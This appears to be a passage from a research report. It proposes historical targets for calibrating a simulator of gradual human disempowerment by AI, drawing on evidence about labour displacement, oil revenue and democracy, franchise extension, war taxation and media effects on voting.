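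In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) names two hopes for any theory: that other scholars can enrich it and that it applies to phenomena nobody anticipated. Flexible proxies help with both, but they also make it harder to recognise when the theory fails.

Turchin and Hoyer (2023), in *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, reply that they expect the theory to fail in many ways and want to learn from the errors. They propose forecasting unrest in as many countries as possible, measuring it by demonstrations, riots and armed conflict, and comparing the theory's drivers with those of other theories. This is the right programme, provided researchers choose the proxies and the criteria for failure before they see the results.

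Zeng, Blank and Schroeder offer a rival theory in *Using AI to model future societal instability*. They expect instability to come from ageing populations and strained welfare budgets, and doubt that recent populism amounts to a crisis. They project that the working-age share of China's population will fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, and so expect the greatest strain there. Their model is a simple extrapolation, but they suggest forecasting tournaments in which social scientists register their predictions in advance. China would be a poor test case for distinguishing the two theories because its number of university graduates is also growing rapidly, so the theory of elite overproduction would predict instability there too. A country with a growing surplus of graduates and sound public finances would be a better test.

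The model in Jochim and Bornholdt's *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) produces recurrent upheavals without including wages or elite numbers. People on a grid adopt opinions from their neighbours, popular opinions spread faster, and nobody returns to an opinion they have given up. A dominant opinion slowly erodes until a new one suddenly replaces it. Jochim and Bornholdt compare the general shape of these transitions with records of political violence, and find that violent events cluster in time in China and the United States but weakly or not at all in the sparser European records. They do not claim to have fitted the history of any country. But if such a different mechanism also generates waves, the existence of waves alone is too weak a pattern to justify preferring Turchin's equations.

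### What history matching would add

Turchin's equations take a fraction of a second to solve, so a modeller could try millions of parameter sets without an emulator. The modeller would vary m, w₀, θ, the wage lag and the exponents on the three components of Ψ. The disagreement between reconstructions of Polish GDP, for instance, is a reasonable starting point for estimating the error in the relative wage.

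Even rough counts of elites would rule out many parameter values. With m = 0.1 and w₀ = 1, the predicted Polish elite share falls by about 12 percentage points between 1998 and 2020. If, for illustration, the surveys showed no change, with a total standard deviation of 1 point, the implausibility would be 12. The predicted change is proportional to m, so with the same w₀ a cutoff of 3 would rule out every m above 0.025.

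The fit also has a ridge at w₀ = 1.06, where the predicted change is close to zero for any m in this range, so the recent data alone would leave m unconstrained. The communist decades help to constrain m, because raising w₀ makes the earlier rise in the elite share even larger. Historians can be confident that most Poles did not belong to the elite in 1990, and even without an exact count, this bound rules out the large values of m that the ridge would otherwise allow.

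Matching Ψ to historical data requires another equation that links it to events, because the index has no units. For example, the modeller could make the expected number of riots per year proportional to some power of Ψ, with random variation around that number representing the triggers that the theory leaves out. Quiet decades then become targets too, so a parameter set fails if it predicts many riots in a calm period. The modeller should run the wage-based equations and at least one rival, such as a model driven by public finances, against the same targets.

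Modellers could still choose convenient proxies when history matching, but they could show how much each choice matters by repeating the match with the alternatives and reporting how the surviving region moves. History matching could also test whether the theory is as general as its supporters hope. After expressing m and w₀ in common units, the modeller can look for values that survive in both the United States and Poland. If there are none, the equations may need another mechanism. Emigration is a candidate, since many young Poles left after the country joined the European Union in 2004, and a large cohort of people in their twenties produced no revolt. If every country instead needs its own m, there is no single historical value to apply to a society in which labour is worth far less than in any of them.

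## Labour displacement episodes as numerical targets

Structural-demographic models mainly describe what follows when wages are low. A simulator of gradual disempowerment also has to calculate how far wages and employment fall when machines take over some kind of work, and how quickly the displaced workers find other work. Several well-documented episodes provide evidence on both. To turn one into a target, the modeller needs a quantity that the simulator can produce, its size, the period over which it changed and the standard deviation of the errors. The modeller also needs to know how much work the machines took over, because otherwise a fall in wages is of little use for estimating a coupling strength.

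### Hand-loom weavers

In the early eighteenth century it took over 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. Weavers still worked by hand, so plentiful cheap yarn made them prosperous. Then the power loom arrived, and in the wage series used by Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Pay in the cotton factories hardly changed, going from 121 to 124 pence. Yet the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, so a simulator in which displaced workers lose their jobs would fail to reproduce this episode.

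The ratio of weavers' pay to factory pay is a better target than the real wage because it needs no price index. The ratio fell from 1.98 to 0.80 in 14 years. Its error is considerable, since weavers were paid by the piece and their output varied. They also seem to have worked longer hours as piece rates fell. If so, weekly pay understates the fall in hourly pay.

The timing is a more serious problem. Acemoglu and Johnson's average wages for the whole cotton industry imply that weavers earned about 165 pence in 1815, so more than half of the fall had already happened. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. Even at the speeds looms reached in the mid-1820s, these could have replaced about 18,000 of the 212,000 hand-loom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the growing number of weavers may explain much of the early fall. A modeller who attributes the whole fall to the power loom will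 make wages in the model respond too strongly to automation.

Spinning is a useful companion target. Machines displaced huge numbers of spinners, but many of them moved into weaving, where pay was rising. To reproduce both episodes with the same parameters, the simulator must represent whether the next stage of production still needs people.

### Output per worker and wages, 1780–1840

Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, the average real wage rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

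Allen explains the delay with a growth model in which only landlords and capitalists save. New technology raises the demand for capital, so profits take a larger share of income. Capitalists save part of those profits, and eventually there is enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity. He calibrated the model to the shares of income going to labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860, and tested it against the shares for the years between.

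Allen chose the rate of technical progress to reproduce output, so the match to output is no evidence for the model. In the data, wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. The model reproduces this stagnation, which is better evidence, because wages would have grown by about 0.45 per cent a year if labour's share had fallen in a straight line between his two calibration years.

The main dispute is about the data. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, rather than 46, and that Allen's preferred price index gives a rise in wages of 18 per cent, rather than 12. Crafts also cites two more optimistic wage series, by Clark and by Humphries and Weisdorf, but sees no good reason to prefer them. The ratio of wage growth to output growth is about 0.26 with Allen's figures and 0.46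 with Crafts's.

| Wage series | Rise in real wage | Rise in output per worker | Change in wage relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, as Allen quotes it | 12% | 46% | −23% |
| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% | 39% | −15% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 39% | −3% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 39% | +5% |

If the modeller sets the target at −15 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, a simulator in which wages keep pace with output has an implausibility of only 1.5. This episode therefore cannot rule out a simulator with no wage lag. Allen replies to Clark that even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a weaker one.

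The modeller also has to choose the right price index, because a target for living standards cannot serve as a target for labour's share of income. Workers' purchasing power depends on the price of food and rent, while labour's share depends on wages relative to the price of everything the country produces. Cotton goods and other exports became much cheaper, so the two measures diverged. Crafts uses the prices of what Britain produced and finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, and that profits grew at the expense of land rents. In Allen's data, labour's share fell to 44.4 per cent.

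### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

In England, threshing grain by hand provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers rioted more than 3,000 times, burning farms and breaking machines. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one.

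Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, a variable that affects riots only through the machines. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Heavy soil did not predict riots before 1830, which supports the method.

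A simple regression gives 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine, while the instrument gives 6.4 to 6.6. The larger figure is hard to take literally. With an average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish, it implies about 0.4 riots per parish from machines alone, more than the actual average of 0.31 from all causes. The standard error of 1.6 allows for a smaller effect, but soil may also have influenced riots other than through machines.

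Unrecorded machines also complicate the simple comparison. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. If the records included the same 11 per cent of machine-using parishes everywhere, and riots in machine-using parishes were equally likely whether or not a machine was on record, nearly half of all parishes would have had machines. The probability of a riot in parishes without machines would then be about 4 per cent, rather than 13.6 per cent.

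Putting this error into the simulation is safer than correcting the data. The modeller simulates machines and riots, deletes about nine in ten machine-using parishes from the simulated records, and compares the resulting probabilities with 26.1 and 13.6 per cent. The modeller should also vary the proportion deleted, because parishes where rioters attacked machines may not be typical.

Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. They treat this as suggestive because it comes from the simple regression. The pattern is still valuable because it ties the effect of job loss on unrest to whether other work is available.

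### US telephone operators

Around 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T then replaced operators with mechanical switches, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied about 2,800 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. When a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost at once.

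The results differ sharply between women who were already operators and women who entered the labour market later. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow women through marriage and name changes, and compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities. Women who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all, with a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

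Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as before. More of them became secretaries, typists or waitresses, and most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work emerging to use the available labour.

This result needs careful reading because the loss was small. Operating had provided about 2 per cent of young women's jobs, and fewer than half of young women worked, so the employment rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point even if none of the lost jobs had been replaced.

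The results did not change after controlling for expected local job growth. This matters because AT&T may have automated first where workers were scarce, which would also have made new jobs easier to find. Some of the timing also looks accidental, since Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924 and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. But displacement seems to have outweighed new work in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Depression. A simulator should therefore let the rate at which people find new work depend on the state of the local economy.

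### Industrial robots and Chinese imports

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared US commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, so that local US conditions would not drive the measure. From 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77 per cent, relative to less exposed zones.

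The main dispute is whether such losses persist once other employers respond. Feigenbaum and Gross note that studies disagree about automation's net effect on jobs, and that some find higher employment in the firms that automate. Jobs may still be lost elsewhere, because a firm that automates can take business from competitors that then lay people off.

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) used a similar design to study Chinese imports. An extra $1,000 of these imports per worker over a decade reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.6 per cent of the working-age population. To separate Chinese competition from changes in American demand, the paper used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. Adão, Kolesár and Morales later showed that designs of this kind tend to understate standard errors, because regions with similar industries experience the same shocks.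 A modeller should therefore use a larger standard error than the published one.

In a follow-up, *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues tracked workers until 2019. Total employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but manufacturing jobs did not return and employment relative to population stayed low. Most of the recovery came from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, and they took jobs in services. As with the telephone operators, the labour market adjusted largely through new workers. The shock came from imports rather than machines, so this episode is better suited to constraining the speed of adjustment than the effect of automation.

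### From regional differences to national effects

A comparison of regions cannot measure anything that affects all of them equally. Let x_r be the exposure of region r, for example its robots per thousand workers, and let x̄ be the national average. Suppose the change in employment is

ΔE_r = −b x_r + g x̄

A regression across regions estimates b, the local loss per robot. It can't estimate g, which covers effects that spread across the country, such as cheaper goods that leave people more to spend on other things, because the term g x̄ is the same in every region and the intercept absorbs it. The national change is (g − b) x̄, so the national loss could be smaller than the regional estimate suggests, or larger if g is negative because displaced workers spend less in other regions too.

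After allowing for trade between commuting zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national loss at about 0.2 percentage points per robot, roughly half the regional figure of 0.39. The difference, g in the notation above, is about 0.19. This adjustment comes from an economic model, so it is less secure than the regional estimate.

National totals alone can be just as misleading. The US telephone industry went from about 135,000 operators in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T could automate it. A modeller who looked only at this series might conclude that automation created jobs for operators.

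The solution is to make the simulator produce the same comparison as the study. The modeller has to:

1. divide the simulated country into regions whose exposure varies as much as in the real data;
2. let goods, spending and people move between them;
3. run the simulator for the same number of years, and record the output with the same gaps as the real records;
4. run the study's regression on that output, with the same controls and instrument where possible;
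5. compare the resulting coefficient with the published one, using the published standard error, the run-to-run variation and an allowance for discrepancy.

The regional coefficient then constrains b but barely constrains g. The modeller also needs a national target, such as total employment or labour's share of income. That target will usually have a much larger error because many other things change at the same time. If the simulator has no regions, the modeller should not compare its national output with −0.39.

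### The targets together

The table gives starting values. The errors do not include model discrepancy, which the modeller has to add.

| Episode | Quantity and size | Time scale | Main uncertainty | Parameter it could constrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | Pay relative to factory workers, from 1.98 to 0.80 | 14 years | Over half the fall came while power looms were few | Response of an occupation's pay to automation and to new entrants |
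| Britain, 1780–1840 | Real wage relative to output per worker, −15% | 60 years | About 10 points; series range from −23% to +5% | Saving out of profits; how easily capital replaces labour |
| Captain Swing riots | Riot probability 26.1% with recorded machines, 13.6% without | Machines 1800–30, riots 1830–32 | Sampling error of about 2 points; most machines unrecorded | Effect of lost work on unrest |
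| Telephone operators, incumbents over 25 | Employment down 7 points | 10 years | Standard error of 2–3 points | Chance that an established worker finds new work |
| Telephone operators, later cohorts | Young operators down 50–80%, employment rate not reduced | Within a decade | The largest possible loss was under one point | Rate at which new work appears |
| US robots | Share of people in work down 0.39 points per robot per thousand workers | 1990–2007 | Regional comparison only | Local job loss b |
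| Chinese imports | Manufacturing jobs down 0.6% of working-age population per $1,000 | 10 years | Published standard error probably too small | Speed of regional adjustment |

These seven pieces of evidence about one coupling strength are not independent. The two rows on operators come from the same event, and the national wage figures include the weavers.

### How far the targets reach

In every episode most of the economy still needed human labour. Hand-loom weavers made up about 4 per cent of Britain's workforce. The working-paper version of Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020) puts telephone operators at 1.9 per cent of American women's employment in 1920. Farm labourers were a much larger group, but threshing machines replaced only their winter work.

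This limits what a modeller can learn about the recovery from the targets. Suppose displaced workers find new work at a constant rate of 20 per cent a year. Under a rival rule, the rate is 20 per cent multiplied by the share of work that machines cannot yet do. With 4 per cent of work automated, half of the displaced workers have new jobs after about 3.5 years under the constant rule and 3.6 under the rival, a difference too small to detect in any historical record. With 90 per cent automated, it still takes 3.5 years under the constant rule but 35 under the rival. Both rules could fit all the targets in the table.

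Allen's explanation for the eventual rise in wages has the same limit. More capital raised wages because workers were needed to use it, and Allen estimates that capital and workers were very hard to substitute for each other. If AI can do the work itself, more investment in it need not raise wages. The economist David Ricardo made this point in an 1821 letter, writing that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all its work.

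These historical changes also took decades. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new kinds of work became widespread in Britain only after about 1850, more than a generation after weavers' pay collapsed. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work, using a technology invented in the 1880s. The modeller should therefore treat the speed of adoption as a separate parameter with a wide range. Otherwise the simulator will reproduce the slow pace of earlier automation, and workers will appear to adjust easily because they had decades to do so.

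### A check against studies from 2025

Recent labour data allow a first test of a simulator calibrated on these episodes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the less exposed ones since late 2022, while older workers' employment held up. They compared workers within the same firms, so a general downturn at a firm cannot explain the gap. Something other than AI that affected the exposed occupations still could, such as a correction after firms hired too many programmers. The 13 per cent is also a difference between occupations, so, like a regional estimate, it does not measure the national loss.

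Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. This is good evidence against large early losses among the Danish workers they studied. It is weaker evidence about young people whom firms never hired, and no evidence about the effects of the more capable systems that came later.

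A modeller might also compare white-collar employment with its earlier trend. Treating a shortfall as lost jobs assumes that the trend would have continued, and the modeller cannot tell from the shortfall how much is due to AI and how much to higher interest rates or earlier overhiring. The shortfall could serve as a rough ceiling on the net loss of white-collar jobs to AI, but not if employment would otherwise have grown faster than the trend.

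A count of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI has a different weakness, because it depends on what employers say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may prefer not to mention it. The count also excludes jobs that firms never filled, so it would miss the effect on young people when firms stop hiring.

The recent evidence is too uncertain to narrow the coupling strengths much, but the pattern by age can still help test a simulator. Among telephone operators, older incumbents suffered the lasting losses and later cohorts found other work. The payroll data show young workers faring worse while older ones keep their jobs. A simulator in which incumbents always bear the losses would not reproduce the payroll pattern. One that lets firms adjust by not hiring could, but it would then have to predict whether the young people find work elsewhere. The payroll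 comparison cannot be used to check that prediction, because it does not follow people who were never hired. The employment rate of everyone aged 22 to 25, whatever their occupation, would be a better target.

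## Political and cultural patterns that bear on human influence

Besides its claims about wages and employment, the disempowerment thesis needs a political claim, that people lose influence when rulers depend less on their work, taxes or military service. In support, Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states extended political rights and built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stage a coup. Kulveit and colleagues' main example of a state that depends little on its citizens is the rentier state, which can ignore them because it lives on outside income such as oil revenue. They give no numbers for any of these claims, but political scientists have studied the effects of oil for decades.

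### Oil revenue and democracy

Extracting oil takes few workers, and a government that sells it can cut taxes and still pay for patronage and police. If dependence on citizens matters, dictatorships with oil should be less likely to become democracies. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that they are. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with a higher oil and gas income per head than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy.

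Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They used data from 1800 to 2006 to compare each country with itself over time. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. A statistical analysis of 163 countries also found no harmful effect on democracy.

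Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and pointed out that comparing oil countries only with their own past leaves out the control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil became much more so. Most of the two centuries are also uninformative, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced significant amounts of oil, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974.

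From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries producing less than $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least that much. With a threshold of $500, the ratio between the two groups' rates was five to one.

Andersen and Ross are right about the control group. Their explanation for the timing is less certain, because oil prices also rose hugely in the 1970s, and they concede that they cannot prove the role of nationalisation without better data. Lall handled missing data differently, averaging over many plausible values for each missing entry, and also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations.

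The size of the effect is uncertain too. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect of oil changed in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. If a modeller set the target at −3 points with a standard deviation of 2, a coupling of zero would have an implausibility of 1.5 and could not be ruled out. The rates at which dictatorships become democracies make a better target, because the effect on the score is an average that includes existing democracies, where oil may have no effect.

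In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner also argue that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia. The small Gulf principalities may also distort the statistics, since the data include only those that survived as separate states. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner no longer find a curse. *Oil and Democracy* (2016) argues that oil revenue and democracy both depend on how a country industrialised, so a correlation between them need not be causal. Ross replies to such arguments that dictatorship and conflict deter oil companies from exploring. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no political effect, troubled countries should therefore have less of it, not more.

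That reply addresses one direction of bias but not Smith and Waldner's point about geography. If most of the evidence comes from a few neighbouring monarchies, a modeller has far fewer independent cases than countries and should widen the error accordingly.

### Blocking democracy and undoing it

The disempowerment thesis is mostly about people who already have political influence, and the evidence from oil is much weaker for them. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, analysed 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on resource revenue made dictatorships less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that experienced oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. In the long run, most became less democratic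 than their comparison group, but those that were already highly democratic before the shock did not. According to Ross, some other studies find that oil stabilises democracies, some find no effect, and a few find that it harms poor democracies with weak institutions.

Norway is the obvious example of a democracy that oil has not damaged. But it still taxes wages and needs its people to work, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a state that needed neither wage taxes nor workers.

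Before nationalisation, when foreign companies kept most of the profits, oil had no detectable effect on democracy. By analogy, AI profits would make a government less dependent on its taxpayers only to the extent that the government collected those profits. If companies kept them, any loss of human influence would have to happen another way, such as through lobbying.

Part of the effect may come from citizens rather than rulers. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more, but a "windfall" treatment did not. A simulator in which only the ruler responds to a change in revenue would leave out the citizens' response.

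### The vote under threat of revolt

Rulers may also share power because they fear an uprising. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that an elite cannot calm a revolt just by promising to redistribute wealth, because people expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, since the new voters can enforce it. Their cases include Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, where unrest preceded reform.

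Aidt and Franck (2015) tested this in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, using the Captain Swing riots, which threshing machines had helped to provoke. Most of the riots happened between the British elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election returned the Parliament that passed the Reform Act of 1832. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that those with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. The rural distress behind the riots could also have turned voters against the old Parliament, but the comparison is still much better evidence than the fact that reform followed unrest nationally.

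Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer a different explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* In their account, politicians can win a small electorate by handing out favours, but must offer a large one public goods such as clean water. Much of the elite also wanted these goods as the towns grew, so reform did not require a threat. Fear of unrest and demand for public goods could both have operated in 1832, but the local pattern of riots measures only the contribution of fear.

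This episode runs opposite to what the disempowerment thesis would suggest, since machines reduced the value of farm labour and the political system became more inclusive within two years. But the labourers gained almost nothing at first. The Act mainly gave the vote to middle-class householders, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. A simulator therefore needs to distinguish between people's economic value and their capacity to cause trouble, and between the group that protests and the group that benefits. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the threat of revolt as well, by letting states predict unrest and suppress it without relying on human soldiers, which no historical government could do.

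### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage compared inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. Countries that mobilised mass armies raised their top rates sharply, while extending the vote had little detectable effect. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they explain this by fairness, arguing that a state that conscripts ordinary people to fight comes under pressure to "conscript" wealth too. Income tax followed a similar path. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, then fell to 25 per cent by 1925.

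War also creates an urgent need for money, which could raise taxes without any appeal to fairness. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, credits technology with making incomes more equal in the twentieth century and denies that war or trade unions can explain the change. In his account, assembly lines and large corporations needed semi-skilled workers, whose wages rose, and a broad, prosperous working class made universal suffrage acceptable to the wealthy.

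Labour is still central to Boix's account, but the account also poses a problem for a simple version of the disempowerment thesis. Nineteenth-century factories depended on huge numbers of unskilled workers, few of whom could vote. Being needed as a group is evidently not enough to give workers political influence if each of them is easy to replace.

By Boix's count, about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and votes for all men in 1914. After the First World War the number rose to 28, or 42 per cent, but by 1940 it had fallen to 13. Military service may help explain the rise, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral and extended the vote at about the same time. Both had mobilised troops, though, and Sweden's elite also feared revolution, so these cases do not separate the effect of military service from that of the threat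 of revolt.

The later decline in the need for mass armies is perhaps the closest historical parallel to automating a state function. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies practical and precision weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1981 to 28 per cent in 1988. Yet nobody lost the vote, and average public social spending in OECD countries rose from about 15 per cent of GDP in 1980 to about 20 per cent in 2019, according to OECD figures.

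Ageing populations explain part of that growth. Pensioners supply little labour and no soldiers, yet they have defended their benefits very successfully at elections. A supporter of the disempowerment thesis can answer that today's workers protect pensions because they expect to need them, and that those workers still pay the taxes.

### Automation and voting

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's exposure to industrial robots much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done for the United States. They estimated each individual's exposure from personal characteristics and earlier local employment patterns, because a person's current job may already be a result of automation. Greater exposure increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. More exposed people were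 also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could affect politics.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) give an idea of the size of the effect by comparing American local labour markets in *Political Machinery*. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if exposure to robots had not increased in the preceding years. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect would have been enough to change the result. Because this study again compares places, it does not measure the national effect.

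The political response may go in a different direction for other technologies. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) found in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* that digitalisation in Britain benefited workers with more education and made them more likely to vote Conservative. A simulator should therefore let the political response depend on whether people gain or lose from a technology.

These studies do not show that displaced workers lost influence. If their votes decided a presidential election, they had considerable influence. The fall in people's confidence that they can affect politics is closer to what the thesis predicts, but it is a change in perception. The voting results are more useful as evidence of a feedback that could slow disempowerment, because governments elected by people who fear automation may restrict it. These studies do not measure whether governments do so, which is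 a separate coupling.

### The thin record on culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has served people tolerably well because ideas need human hosts. Practices that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it. AI could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, some of which could easily reproduce the personality.

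There is very little quantitative evidence for this part of the thesis, because researchers have no agreed measure of how well a culture serves people, and because people have always produced nearly all culture. Researchers have, however, measured how a new source of information changes votes.

One of the best-documented cases is Fox News, a conservative American television channel that began in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies had added it in about 20 per cent of towns, and which towns received it was largely a matter of chance after controlling for their other characteristics. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared election results in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel. They estimate that it persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its non-Republican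 viewers to vote Republican, depending on the estimate of its audience.

The effect seems to have grown. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimates it using the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable system. The paper's model implies that removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by about half a point in 2000 and more than six points in 2008. The 2008 figure depends heavily on assumptions about how viewers' opinions develop over time, so it should have a much larger error than the estimate from the comparison of towns.

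The effect of a medium also depends on who controls it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled the political news. The effect reversed within weeks of Hitler's appointment as chancellor. A model that couples "media technology" to "human influence" with a fixed sign would fail to reproduce this reversal.

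These results can constrain how strongly changes in content affect votes over a few years. They provide very little evidence about what would happen if people no longer made the content, so a modeller has to rely on wide bounds from experts for that coupling.

### The historical argument over the thesis

Researchers disagree about how much political influence ordinary people have now. Kulveit and colleagues describe today's institutions as fairly well aligned with what people want. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once those of the wealthy and of interest groups were included. If so, average Americans had little political influence to lose, even though the economy depended on their work. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and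 Wlezien, 2017) replies that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of these questions, and that the rich prevailed in only 53 per cent of the disagreements. The starting level of influence should therefore be a separate parameter with a wide range.

Prosperity provides a more hopeful argument. Boix finds that democracy is more common in richer and more equal countries, and that wealth weakens the harmful effect of inequality. The rich have less reason to resist elections when losing one would barely reduce their well-being. American median earnings stagnated after 1975 while productivity doubled, and the share of Americans who thought politicians cared about their opinions fell from almost 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Even so, Boix saw little evidence in 2023 that any developed country had ceased to be democratic. If AI makes countries much richer, that wealth could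 protect people's influence for a long time.

But Boix also notes that the rich dictatorships are mainly oil exporters, so national wealth may protect democracy only when it comes from the work of a broad population. These oil exporters are the best historical evidence for the disempowerment thesis, although that evidence comes largely from the same few Gulf states that Smith and Waldner consider unrepresentative.

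Kulveit and colleagues can answer most counterexamples by pointing out that every past society still depended on people for something. This is true, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because no surviving democracy could then count against it. To make it testable, a modeller has to state how much influence people would lose when one kind of dependence declines and the others remain.

### Patterns as requirements on a simulator

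The table states what a simulator should reproduce. As with the labour targets, the sizes are only starting values.

| Pattern | Direction and rough size | Delay | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships whose governments control oil income | Become democratic at between a fifth and a half of the usual rate | Clearer over five years than one | Brief changes in income have no consistent effect |
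| Established democracies with oil | No consistent loss of democracy | Decades | Not applicable |
| Swing riots and the Reform Act | More nearby riots, more seats for reform | Months to the election; over 50 years until most labourers could vote | The vote was not withdrawn |
| Mass mobilisation and taxes on the rich | US top rate from 7% to 77% | 3 years | Down to 25% within 7 years of the war |
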